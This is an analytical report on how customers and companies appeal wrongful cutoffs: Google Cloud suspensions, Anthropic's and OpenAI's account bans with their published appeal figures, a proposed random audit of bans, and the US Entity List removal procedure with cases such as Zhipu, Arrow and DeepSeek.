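On October 24, 2025, an automated check that Ayer had added after the first episode alerted him that the connections were failing again. This time he could log in, and he soon received emails saying that Google had reinstated his projects "based on information that [I] have provided". He had received no email about a suspension, and he does not mention having appealed.

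A week later the check failed again. The console now showed an appeal form and a notice of a terms-of-service violation, with no details. Ayer appealed that Friday. On Sunday Google notified him by automated email that it had suspended his access completely. On Monday his article reached the front page of Hacker News. Google reinstated most of the projects shortly afterwards and the rest within hours.

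He never learned the reason for any of the three suspensions. Google's enforcement was also inconsistent, since one customer's connection kept working throughout even though it belonged to the same suspended project as the others.

Ayer concluded that he could not rely on Google for live services. His alternatives were a long-lived key, which is less secure because it can leak, and a seven-step setup that each customer would have to complete. He expected to choose the setup, though it was harder. Railway decided to keep Google only as a backup. Both companies had their accounts back but still went to the expense of redesigning their systems, because they expected Google to suspend them again.

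### Google's documented appeal route

Google can suspend a single project, a customer's access to Google Cloud, the billing account that pays for it, or the owner's entire Google account. Google Cloud promises in its guidelines to email the owner of a suspended project with instructions for appealing. The owner then signs in to the console and files the appeal there. Google Cloud asks for five things:

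- what caused the problem;
- what the customer has done to fix it;
- whether the behavior was intentional;
- the billing account's identification code;
- whether someone had broken into the project.

In its *Policy violations FAQ*, Google promises that a team member will reply to an appeal within two business days.

The form suits a customer who knows what went wrong, such as one who published a password by accident. An innocent customer who is given no reasons has no cause to describe and nothing to fix. Google concedes in the FAQ that its algorithms may, "in extremely rare instances", mistake intended behavior for malicious behavior. It invites customers in that position to send a business justification, but they have to guess which behavior to justify. Because algorithms do the flagging, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case.

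Railway's report mentions the urgent ticket and the account manager, but not this form. Ayer used the form, and the next message he received announced a wider suspension. He appealed on a Friday and regained access the following Monday, within two business days, so Google may have met its own deadline. Nobody told him whether his appeal had succeeded.

The process works worst for people who cannot log in. Under the guidelines, someone with a disabled Google account should contact support by logging in to "your Google account". On May 7, 2026, twelve days before Railway's outage, a Google community manager posted advice for customers stuck in appeals. *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (ErikaB, 2026) explained that a decision could take up to three weeks, that ordinary support staff could not see an appeal's status, and that a duplicate appeal could send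 the customer to the back of the queue. Locked-out customers could use a contact form, but they had to give their project's code and state why Google had suspended it, neither of which Ayer could have done in 2024.

A lockout can also block access to evidence. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the owner of an events app denied the accusation but could not open the logs that would have shown what the software had been doing. In *Requesting Help*, a developer had a detailed analysis of the problem, but the appeal form allowed only 500 characters.

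### Who gets to speak to a person

Other small customers report waiting far longer than two days. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a developer using Google's AI models reported getting no reply for more than 14 days. *Google Cloud project suspension appeal* (2025) describes three appeals filed in 19 days, and a student who posted *Google Cloud account restricted for Gemini API project* (2026) had waited over a month.

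These accounts overrepresent bad cases, since customers whose appeals succeed quickly have little reason to write about them. They are also one-sided, and not all of the customers were blameless. The student accepted that the project might have broken Google's rules, and the customer with three appeals had removed software that was repeatedly calling Google's systems. Google has admitted to waits of up to three weeks, which is better evidence that the delays are real but does not show how common they are. Google reports cutting wrongful suspensions of advertisers by over 80 percent, but its pages on cloud appeals give no comparable figure.

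Railway could call an account manager because it spends about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack. Its size did not prevent the suspension, despite promises Google had made eight years earlier. The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) reports that, after a customer complained publicly about a sudden suspension, Google said it would stop automatically suspending established customers with offline billing for suspected fraud. Google also said it would give those who paid online five days to fix a problem, and have a second person check other fraud cases before suspending anyone. Given its size, Railway probably pays by invoice, so the promise should have protected it from an automatic fraud suspension. Google could answer that mining is abuse, not fraud, or that the policy has since changed.

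Paid support can help customers who have no account manager, and at least one locked-out customer reached a human agent by upgrading. But a suspension may also block access to paid support. The developer with the 14-day wait could not buy a support plan, apparently because the account did not belong to a registered organization. In the Hacker News discussion, someone who had run the website Fatherly around 2017 recalled spending about $10,000 a month with Google. When Google suspended the account, the site lost everything, including its premium support. After about eight hours, a technician said that the site had been mining bitcoin, which the commenter called "laughably untrue". Google restored the account after twelve hours, blamed its abuse detection and gave a credit of about $100.

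Publicity may have helped SSLMate, although Monday was also the first working day after the appeal. A reader of Ayer's article who had a similar problem got a response by messaging Google Cloud on X. If publicity works, it favors people who write well and have an audience, and it requires them to tell their customers that Google has suspended them.

### What a mistake would cost a small AI developer

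The hypothetical start-up with 256 chips pays $640 an hour for them. An eight-hour outage like Railway's would waste at most $5,120 of chip time if Google kept charging for it. The start-up would also lose whatever the run had computed since its last checkpoint, which would be at most another $3,840 of chip time with checkpoints every six hours. It could survive this if it got the same chips back and its trial customers were patient.

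A three-week appeal would be far worse for the start-up. Its product would be offline throughout, and the appeal would outlast the 12 days of training that remained when the provider suspended the account. The caps and exclusions in the standard contract would let the start-up recover little of its losses. It would also have no account manager, and perhaps only basic support. A small customer might go out of business because of the same mistake that might set a large customer back by a night.

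A quick suspension can also save an honest customer from a large bill. Cryptocurrency miners often use stolen credentials, and Google generally holds customers responsible for charges run up on resources they failed to secure. But Google could stop the machines while still giving the owner access to the logs, stored data and support.

A small developer can reduce the damage in advance. Google recommends giving every project more than one owner and naming a contact for suspension notices, and Ayer's experience suggests keeping the project codes somewhere outside Google. The most useful precaution is probably to copy checkpoints regularly to another provider, under an account with a different login. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension, and may permanently remove some resources if a billing account stays invalid too long. With a recent copy, the developer could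 continue training elsewhere while it waited for Google's answer, if it could find and afford the chips.

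## Anthropic's account bans: what published appeal figures show

Measuring how often appeals to a private company succeed requires a count of all appeals, which complaints from suspended Google customers cannot provide. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude AI models, reports on its Transparency Hub that from January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

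These bans cut off access to hosted models, not rented chips. Customers use the Claude app or connect their own software to Claude through an API (application programming interface), and never handle the model itself. A ban therefore cannot interrupt a training run or lock a developer out of its own weights. It can take down a product built on Claude, though the developer may be able to switch to another company's model. The figures are still relevant to cloud suspensions because Anthropic, like Google, uses automated checks to look for misuse among a huge number of customers and reviews its own decisions on appeal.

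### Grounds for a ban and the appeal form

Anthropic's help page lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from a location it does not serve, and breaking its terms of service. Software does much of the detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that each monitor conversations for a particular kind of harm, and a separate system that compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. The report's overview does not state how often a person checks a finding before Anthropic bans the account.

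Bans based on location can rest on quite indirect evidence. *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, a September 2026 exclusive by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, relies on unnamed sources, who said Anthropic had just closed the Claude accounts of many AWS and Microsoft customers in Greater China. Sales staff had earlier found people in Africa and the Americas to open accounts for such customers. Anthropic reportedly identified one Singapore account because of a Sunday that was a working day in China to make up for a holiday, presumably because the account was busy that day. If so, the inference may well have been right, but a Singapore company that worked that Sunday would have looked the same.

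To appeal, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic sets no deadline for replying and warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal. It does not promise to tell users which conversation or rule led to the ban.

Anthropic does more than Google to preserve users' access to their data. Banned users can export it without asking anyone, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. Customers locked out by Google sometimes could not reach their own logs.

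Businesses have slightly different procedures. If Anthropic has put an organization on hold for unusual activity, a member whose account is in good standing can click a button to request a review. API customers get warnings based on violations across their entire account, so a developer with thousands of users could presumably get one because of violations by a few of them.

### Two very different error rates

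Anthropic has published the same counts for some earlier periods, including the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in January 2026, the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
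| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

If the overturned bans were the only wrong ones in the first half of 2026, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 of 11.4 million accounts, or about 0.4 percent. If all bans were wrong as often as reviewers found appealed bans to be, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, or 10.6 percent. Both estimates use the same published figures, but the second is nearly 29 times the first.

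A short formula shows why the range is so wide. Let *r* be the share of appealed bans that were wrong and *q* the share of unappealed bans that were wrong. Then

overall error rate = 0.035 × *r* + 0.965 × *q*

Appeals provide some evidence about *r*, but the result depends almost entirely on *q*, which nobody outside Anthropic can estimate from the appeals. Even if only 1 percent of the unappealed bans were wrong, there would be another 110,000 mistakes, and the appeal process would have corrected little more than a quarter of the total.

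### Why neither rate can be taken as the true one

Spammers may have opened many of the 11.4 million accounts in bulk, though this is a guess because Anthropic does not break the total down by ground or by type of account. A spammer who expects to lose accounts has little reason to appeal. If 10 million of the bans were of this kind and every appeal came from the other 1.4 million, successful appeals would amount to 3 percent of the bans on real customers, far more than the 0.4 percent for all bans.

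Some people who broke no rules also fail to appeal. A casual user can open an account with another AI company in minutes, and someone who gets no specific reason for a ban may assume that an appeal is hopeless. But people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so mistakes are probably more common among appealed bans than among the rest. That makes 1.2 million more likely to be too high than too low, though the true number could still be higher because reviewers can also make mistakes.

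A reviewer who sees the same conversation with the same label from the classifier may repeat the first error. If reviewers caught only half of the mistakes that reached them, 84,000 of the appealed bans were wrong. But some reversals may have given second chances to users who did break a rule.

Some appeals from late June were probably still undecided when Anthropic counted, and some of the 42,000 reversals may concern bans from 2025. Dividing reversals by appeals therefore gives only a rough idea of a user's chances of winning an appeal.

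The change since 2025 is also hard to interpret. Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next, but reversals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate. Its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, which would be an improvement, or it may have started banning a different mix of people. Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described enforcing only its usage policy, while its 2026 pages also mention its terms of service and supported regions policy.

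The reversal rates in *Mathews* varied for similar reasons, and removal figures for government lists also cover only those who ask.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

An appeal count could miss mistaken suspensions like those at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. It did not give the cause or the number of accounts.

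Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the timestamped notices, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the mistaken suspensions at 15:19. It reported at 19:09 that it had restored access, but two hours later it was still finding affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, after emailing them about their accounts and subscriptions.

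OpenAI corrected the error reasonably quickly for the users it recognized as affected, and they did not each have to prove their innocence. But if a company restores accounts in bulk without waiting for appeals, its appeal figures may leave out some of its clearest mistakes.

Users who had to rely on an appeal describe a worse experience. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the user rvarella reported receiving a ban email on June 5 and then an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff confirmed a known error and suggested appealing again, but rvarella said the system did not allow it. The staff then replied that the relevant team had reviewed the account and would not change its decision, and that they could not explain the decision. They directed rvarella to a privacy portal to request a copy of the data.

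OpenAI may have had a separate and valid reason for this ban. The user could not tell, and asked how to disprove an accusation "that I don't even understand". In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, support staff acknowledged that a user's appeal might have been processed before the general fix. If so, a reviewer may have upheld a suspension that OpenAI later recognized as a mistake.

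More complaints followed in late June, when several paying users reported sudden deactivations in the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*. An OpenAI employee replied that the team was investigating but had no timeframe. OpenAI eventually emailed one user, admitting that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologizing. The account was back on the free plan, although the user had paid on June 7 and lost access on June 25. Another user reported being rejected within ten minutes of appealing. A person could read a short file in that time, but probably couldn't check much of what the user claimed.

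OpenAI gave no explanation, so users suggested their own. Some blamed a billing fault affecting subscriptions bought through Google Play. Others pointed to a different notice, in which OpenAI admitted that its abuse and fraud systems were wrongly limiting how much some accounts could use Codex, its coding tool. That notice was about usage limits, not bans, and any link between the two remains speculation.

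Users reported another round of account deactivations in November. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a subscriber whom OpenAI accused of being linked to a previously closed account. The subscriber denied ever having another account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. 每日经济新闻's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted on November 8 that OpenAI had not published an explanation or a total. Unlike in June, OpenAI had not admitted a mistake, and these complaints alone do not show that it made one.

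### Bans for suspected cyber misuse

In some of the June cases, the user and OpenAI may agree on what the user did but disagree on whether it was abuse. *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* is a post by a developer who lost an account on June 21. The developer's team had used Codex to scan for vulnerabilities in an app that, according to the post, the team built and operated. OpenAI rejected the appeal and called its decision final. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter blamed his deactivation on résumés he had pasted into ChatGPT to screen candidates for jobs in offensive security, where people are authorized to attack systems to find their weaknesses. He received a form rejection that ruled out any further appeal.

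Both stories are plausible but unverified. An attacker would also claim to own the target. Scanning one's own server and scanning a stranger's can involve identical requests, and the conversation doesn't establish who registered the server or whether its owner consented. The reviewer therefore has to ask for evidence rather than reread the conversation, and the user has to know which activity needs explaining. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complained that a warning had not identified the prompt or the policy at issue.

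OpenAI concedes in *Cybersecurity checks*, its rules for API customers, that its system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. The rules are milder than the bans users describe. OpenAI can suspend access to particular models while it reviews the activity. The customer gets an error code that identifies cybersecurity as the problem, and can contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. If a developer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the developer's whole organization can lose access.

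OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described an even lighter measure for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would send suspicious requests to a less capable model, and users could regain access to the stronger one by verifying their identity. In most cases, it planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts. But verification did not reliably prevent a ban. Two users in the late June thread said they had lost their accounts even though OpenAI had approved them for security work, one of them through its Trusted Access for Cyber program.

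### How a random audit would measure the error rate

To estimate how many bans are wrong, a company could investigate a random sample of all its bans, whether or not the users appealed. It should draw the sample when it imposes the bans, since users may later delete their accounts. The reviewers should not know what the classifier or the first reviewer decided. It would also help to include some accounts that the company never banned, so that reviewers could not assume every account had broken the rules.

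If an audit of 2,000 randomly chosen bans found 40 mistakes, or 2 percent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 160,000 to 300,000 were wrongful, a far narrower range than 42,000 to 1.2 million. Reviewing 2,000 bans would be a modest task for a company that received 398,000 appeals in six months.

However, a simple random sample would include too few developers for the company to learn much about them. If business API accounts made up one in a thousand bans, the sample would contain about two. The company would need to sample business accounts separately, and preferably each ground for a ban as well, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

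Auditors would also have to contact some users. In a case like the vulnerability scan, they could ask for proof that the team controlled the server. They should report cases they could not resolve instead of counting them as correct bans. Having two reviewers judge the same account separately would show how often trained people disagree. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the rule is unclear, which a better classifier would not fix. An outside auditor would be more credible than the company's own staff, but would need access to private conversations.

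Auditors could use the same method to find dangerous customers whom the company failed to ban. They would sample accounts that are still open, concentrating on those that came close to triggering a ban, because serious misuse is probably too rare to show up in a small random sample.

A cloud provider could audit its suspensions in much the same way, but it often cannot see what a customer's code does, so it would rely more on the customer's answers. It would also need to separate established customers from new accounts opened with stolen cards. Google's pages on cloud appeals do not give the three basic counts that Anthropic publishes. If providers published those counts and the results of an audit, and counted suspensions in the same way, developers could compare the risk of wrongful suspension when choosing a provider.

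## The Entity List: how a listed AI developer asks for removal

Federal regulations entitle a company on the US government's Entity List to ask for removal. They also name the agencies that decide and set a deadline for their vote. The suspended customers of Google and OpenAI had no such procedure. A listed company may still wait years, because the regulations make removal harder than listing and do not require officials to explain a refusal.

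The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the Entity List, and the End-User Review Committee decides whom to add or remove. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

### The standard for listing

BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) set the current standard for listing. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. US courts use similar words for the suspicion police need to briefly stop someone on the street, which is far less than proof.

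BIS gave five examples of conduct that could justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the military of a government that the State Department has designated as a sponsor of terrorism;
- making, servicing or transferring conventional weapons in a way that harms US interests;
- obstructing an official check on how a buyer uses American goods;
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of export violations.

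BIS's examples don't include AI research, but BIS called them illustrative. A company can be listed for conduct that breaks no US law and involves no American product. One commenter on the draft rule wanted to protect companies that obey their own countries' laws. BIS refused because that would have undermined the list's purpose.

Another commenter, a former government employee, warned that much of the intelligence used in licensing decisions was outdated or of poor quality, and recommended using only what the Director of National Intelligence had certified. BIS preferred to let the committee judge reliability case by case. That is reasonable if the committee judges well, but developers can't point out that evidence is outdated without seeing it.

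BIS cannot use this rule to list "U.S. persons". If the start-up in the earlier example is an American company, BIS cannot list it this way, though it could list a subsidiary incorporated abroad.

### What a listing restricts, and whether it covers rented compute

Once a company is on the list, BIS requires a license to export, re-export or transfer certain items when the company is a party to the transaction. Each entry specifies which items, often everything subject to US export rules, including many products made abroad with American parts or technology. The entry also sets the review policy for license applications, often a "presumption of denial", which means officials will normally refuse them.

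An Entity List designation generally does not, by itself, bar a developer from renting compute from a US cloud provider. The restriction applies to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. A developer who rents compute in an American data center receives the results of its calculations, but the chips stay there. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS accepted that selling computing capacity is a service and that export rules do not cover the service itself.

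However, the provider may need a license if it also sends the developer controlled software. In May 2025 BIS warned that a provider may also need one if it knows that a Chinese customer will use the provider's chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Shipping servers to a foreign data center built for one listed developer would also be risky, since BIS could regard the developer as the servers' real user.

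In November, BIS (2026) issued a broader rule on remote access to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it can apply to a company that is on no list.

A listed developer would probably lose its American cloud account even if some services remained legal. Being listed breaches Amazon's standard terms, and a provider has little to gain from working out which services it can still legally sell to one suspicious customer. The developer might then have to persuade the committee to remove it from the list before any provider would reconsider.

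### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI

In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and several of its subsidiaries. In a brief published explanation, BIS accused them of advancing China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but identified no model, contract or military customer. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It also said the listing would not substantially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology itself.

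Zhipu would find it hard to answer this accusation in a petition. If BIS had named a contract with a military institute, Zhipu could have produced the contract or denied that it existed. But a company can't easily prove that its research never helped an army, especially if it publishes models for anyone to download.

Zhipu stayed in business after the listing. A year later, it sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. The listing may still have hurt the company, since nobody knows how Zhipu would have done without it. The US already required licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to any Chinese company, so for Zhipu the listing mainly added restrictions on more ordinary hardware, software and technology.

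BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, in March 2025, saying that it developed large AI models and chips for defense purposes. The academy said the decision had no factual basis and demanded that BIS withdraw it, but a public protest does not start the removal procedure. Petitions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a listed organization has filed one unless it says so.

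### From request to written answer

A listed company starts by writing to the committee's chair at the Commerce Department. The request must be in English and give reasons for removing or changing the entry. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026). That estimate seems too low for a company that has to guess what evidence it needs to rebut.

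BIS first conducts its own review, which has no published time limit. BIS warns in its published guidance that it may therefore take longer than its 30-day time frame for appeals. After this review, the chair sends the request and supporting information to all the member agencies.

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires the agencies to vote within 30 days of the chair first circulating the request, unless they unanimously agree to postpone. The listing stays in force in the meantime. The procedure gives the company no hearing and no right to see what the agencies tell one another.

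An agency that dislikes the result can escalate the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are more senior officials, then to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The company can't escalate the matter itself, so it helps to have at least one agency on its side. Any one agency can block a removal in the End-User Review Committee, where the vote must be unanimous, but the wording of the supplement implies that the two higher bodies can decide by majority. An agency that supports removal might therefore still win the case at a higher level.

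The process ends with a letter to the company from Commerce's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. The letter must state the decision and that it is final, but it need not give reasons. The rules do not stop a refused company from applying again, though it may not know what to change.

During the 2008 rulemaking, commenters asked for advance notice of listings and a right to appeal refusals. BIS thought both unnecessary because a listed company could appeal if BIS denied a license for a sale to it. This is a poor substitute because the company would first need a seller willing to apply for a license that officials will normally refuse. The appeal would also be about that sale, so the company would stay on the list even if it won.

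If the agencies approve a removal, the restrictions end only when BIS publishes the change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The supplement sets no deadline for publication.

The committee can also find mistakes without a petition, because it is supposed to check whether the reasons for each listing still apply and whether names and addresses are correct. In 2008 BIS planned to do this at least once a year. The supplement now requires only "regular" reviews, although BIS still describes them as annual in its guidance. In principle these reviews could help companies that never petition, much as a random audit of account bans would, but the supplement does not require the committee to publish the results.

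### A majority to list, unanimity to remove

Suppose that four agencies vote on a proposal, and each votes yes with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority requires at least three votes:

4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.65

Unanimity requires all four:

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

With equally strong support, a proposal to list a company would therefore pass 65 percent of the time, and a proposal to remove it would pass 24 percent of the time. The agencies would split two against two on another 26 percent of proposals to list, which would then go up to the advisory committee because neither side had a majority.

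Real votes are not independent. The agencies read much of the same intelligence, discuss cases before voting, and answer to the same President. One agency may defer to another that knows the company better, or trade its support for a vote in a different case. The table shows the effect of this dependence if each agency's chance of voting yes stays at 0.7.

| Voting arrangement | Majority | Unanimity |
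|---|---|---|
| Four agencies, independently | 65% | 24% |
| Five agencies, independently | 84% | 17% |
| Four agencies, as a bloc half the time and otherwise independently | 68% | 47% |
| Four agencies, always as a bloc | 70% | 70% |

If the agencies always vote together, the two rules give the same result. Adding the Treasury as a fifth independent voter makes listing easier and removal harder. The example is also artificial because it uses 0.7 for both questions, when an agency that readily votes to list companies may rarely vote to remove them.

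The stricter removal rule guards against wrongly removing a dangerous company, which could then acquire technology that nobody can take back. One agency may have intelligence that the others lack, and unanimity lets it stop a mistaken removal. But the rule can also keep a company on the list when most of the committee no longer thinks it belongs there. If three agencies favor removal and one objects, the company stays, even though a proposal to list it would fail if the same three agencies opposed it.

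### Companies that got off the list

*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025), a law student's article in the *Administrative Law Review*, describes several slow removals. BIS listed Hefei Bitland, a Chinese computer maker, in July 2020 and removed it in October 2024. Vortex Electronics, FIMCO FZE and Hosoda Taiwan each spent about three years on the list before BIS removed them in 2017 and 2018.

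The 30 days in the regulations start when the chair circulates a request, but Moloney measures from listing to removal. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for her view that the committee takes far longer than 30 days. Hefei Bitland was on the list for more than four years, but the dates do not show how much of that time the committee took. The company may have petitioned late or more than once, or BIS may have spent years on its internal review.

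BIS also gives little detail in its published reasons for removal. For Hefei Bitland, it cited information it had received through the removal procedure and the committee's own review, from which the next petitioner can learn almost nothing about what persuaded the agencies.

By contrast, Arrow China Electronics Trading, part of the American electronics distributor Arrow, was on the list for only about a month, from October 9 to November 10, 2025. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that Arrow got BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action.

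BIS (2025) attributed the removal to new information about how Arrow China related to several business names on the list and to promises of stricter export compliance. It also deleted six names from the entry for Arrow's Hong Kong company but left the company itself on the list, with a presumption of denial for license applications.

Arrow's case shows that the procedure can work within weeks. Arrow had an American parent and a problem it could partly solve with documents and better checks on its customers. An AI developer would find this harder if the government objected to its research, since it might have to give up some of its main work. Diplomacy may also have helped Arrow, whose removal took effect the same day BIS suspended a major export rule after trade talks with China.

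The success rate of removal requests is unknown. BIS publishes every removal in the Federal Register but does not report how many requests it refuses. It expects about 20 requests a year, but that figure is an estimate of the paperwork burden on applicants, not a count. It also includes requests to leave the Unverified List, a separate list of companies whose details BIS could not confirm. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate even a flawed overturn rate like the one Anthropic's figures allow.

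### The hold on listing DeepSeek

A company can stay off the list even after the committee votes to add it. In June 2026 a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, reported that the agencies had approved listings the previous year for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. According to two unnamed sources, the Trump administration had not published the listings because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China.

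A source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid adding Chinese companies to the Entity List (齐, 2026, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*). BIS did not respond directly to the report, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, against bad actors.

Malay Mail (2026), which also carried the story, described the period since October 2025 as the longest in over a decade without an update. This must refer to additions, because BIS removed Arrow China in November. A decision to spare Chinese companies for the sake of trade talks would explain the gap well, though the gap does not prove the sources right about that motive.

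A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Another source said that some of the companies awaiting publication had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. Delaying publication for diplomatic reasons left dangerous companies free to buy American technology if the agencies' evidence was good, but if the evidence was weak, the delay protected some of them from a mistake that the committee had failed to catch.

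Foreign policy is a lawful ground for listing a company, so officials may properly consider diplomacy. But a petitioner cannot answer a diplomatic reason with evidence about its own conduct. A company could win the committee's vote for removal and still have to wait for relations between the two governments to improve before the removal is published.

As long as the listing remained unpublished, DeepSeek could not petition for removal, because only a listed company can do so. A cautious American supplier could still read the news and stop dealing with DeepSeek.

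China's foreign ministry responded to the report by accusing the US of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted a view that a pause would be "a positive signal" for relations.

### Companies owned by listed companies

Restrictions can also spread through ownership. In 2008 BIS intended to decide case by case whether to list a parent or subsidiary, but in September 2025 it replaced this approach with a rule on affiliates. Under that rule, a foreign company would face the same restrictions as its owners if listed companies together held at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. For example, the rule would cover an unlisted AI start-up in Singapore if one listed company held 30 percent of it and another held 20 percent.

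The start-up would get no notice, and each seller would have to work out who owned it. Under the rule, affiliates could ask the committee to change an owner's entry so that it no longer applied to them. But a company would first have to realize that the rule covered it, and its request would then need the same unanimous vote.

The affiliates rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. BIS had estimated that the first suspension would reduce license applications by 245. That figure excludes sellers who would have dropped a customer instead of applying.

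BIS did not explain why it chose its date, but China chose nearly the same one. On November 9, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would extend its suspension of export controls on 16 US companies and other organizations for two months from the next day. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes the extension to an agreement reached in trade talks. A majority-owned AI developer therefore has to plan for restrictions that could return in January, depending partly on negotiations it has no part in.

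### What a court will review

Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, tried to get off the list through the courts. BIS had listed it in July 2020, in the same notice as Hefei Bitland, over alleged forced labor. Changji and its Hong Kong parent denied the accusation and sued in 2021. A district judge refused their request for a preliminary injunction, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

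Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack adequate evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Entity List, exempts export-control decisions from this review. Changji therefore had to argue that the Commerce Department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Such a claim succeeds only if the agency has plainly violated a clear and specific limit in the statute.

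Changji argued that the 2018 act allowed listings for threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the listing provision did not mention human rights. But another provision let the department take any other action needed to carry out the act, unless the law prohibited it. The court found no clear prohibition, so Changji was unlikely to win.

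The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Changji had used forced labor. This is the most important limit for an AI developer, because an *ultra vires* claim gives a court little room to consider an argument like Zhipu's that its listing has no factual basis. Zhipu would also have a weaker legal argument than Changji, because the act expressly covers foreign military programs that could threaten the United States.

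A constitutional claim might get further, but only for a developer with enough property or presence in the United States to have constitutional rights. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, met that condition. The President, citing national security, had ordered it to sell wind-farm projects it had bought in Oregon. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

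Moloney thinks listings may face closer scrutiny after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves and stop deferring to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. She still expects judges to uphold most listings, given the agencies' expertise. The effect may be even smaller than she suggests, because the Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the 2018 act exempts listings from that law's review provisions. A judge can interpret the export law independently and still find no violation clear enough for an *ultra vires* claim.

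Companies can get fuller court review of the Pentagon's separate list of "Chinese military companies" than of the Entity List, because they can challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act. In November 2026 the Pentagon removed the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec from its list after a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). The injunction made the Pentagon change its list while the case continued.

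### Secrecy, speed and Moloney's proposals

Moloney objects on due process grounds that companies learn too little about why they are listed, wait too long for an answer and have almost no recourse after a refusal. She supports the list and wants BIS to keep broad powers. She thinks better explanations would make BIS's decisions easier to defend in court and show companies how to reduce the risk.

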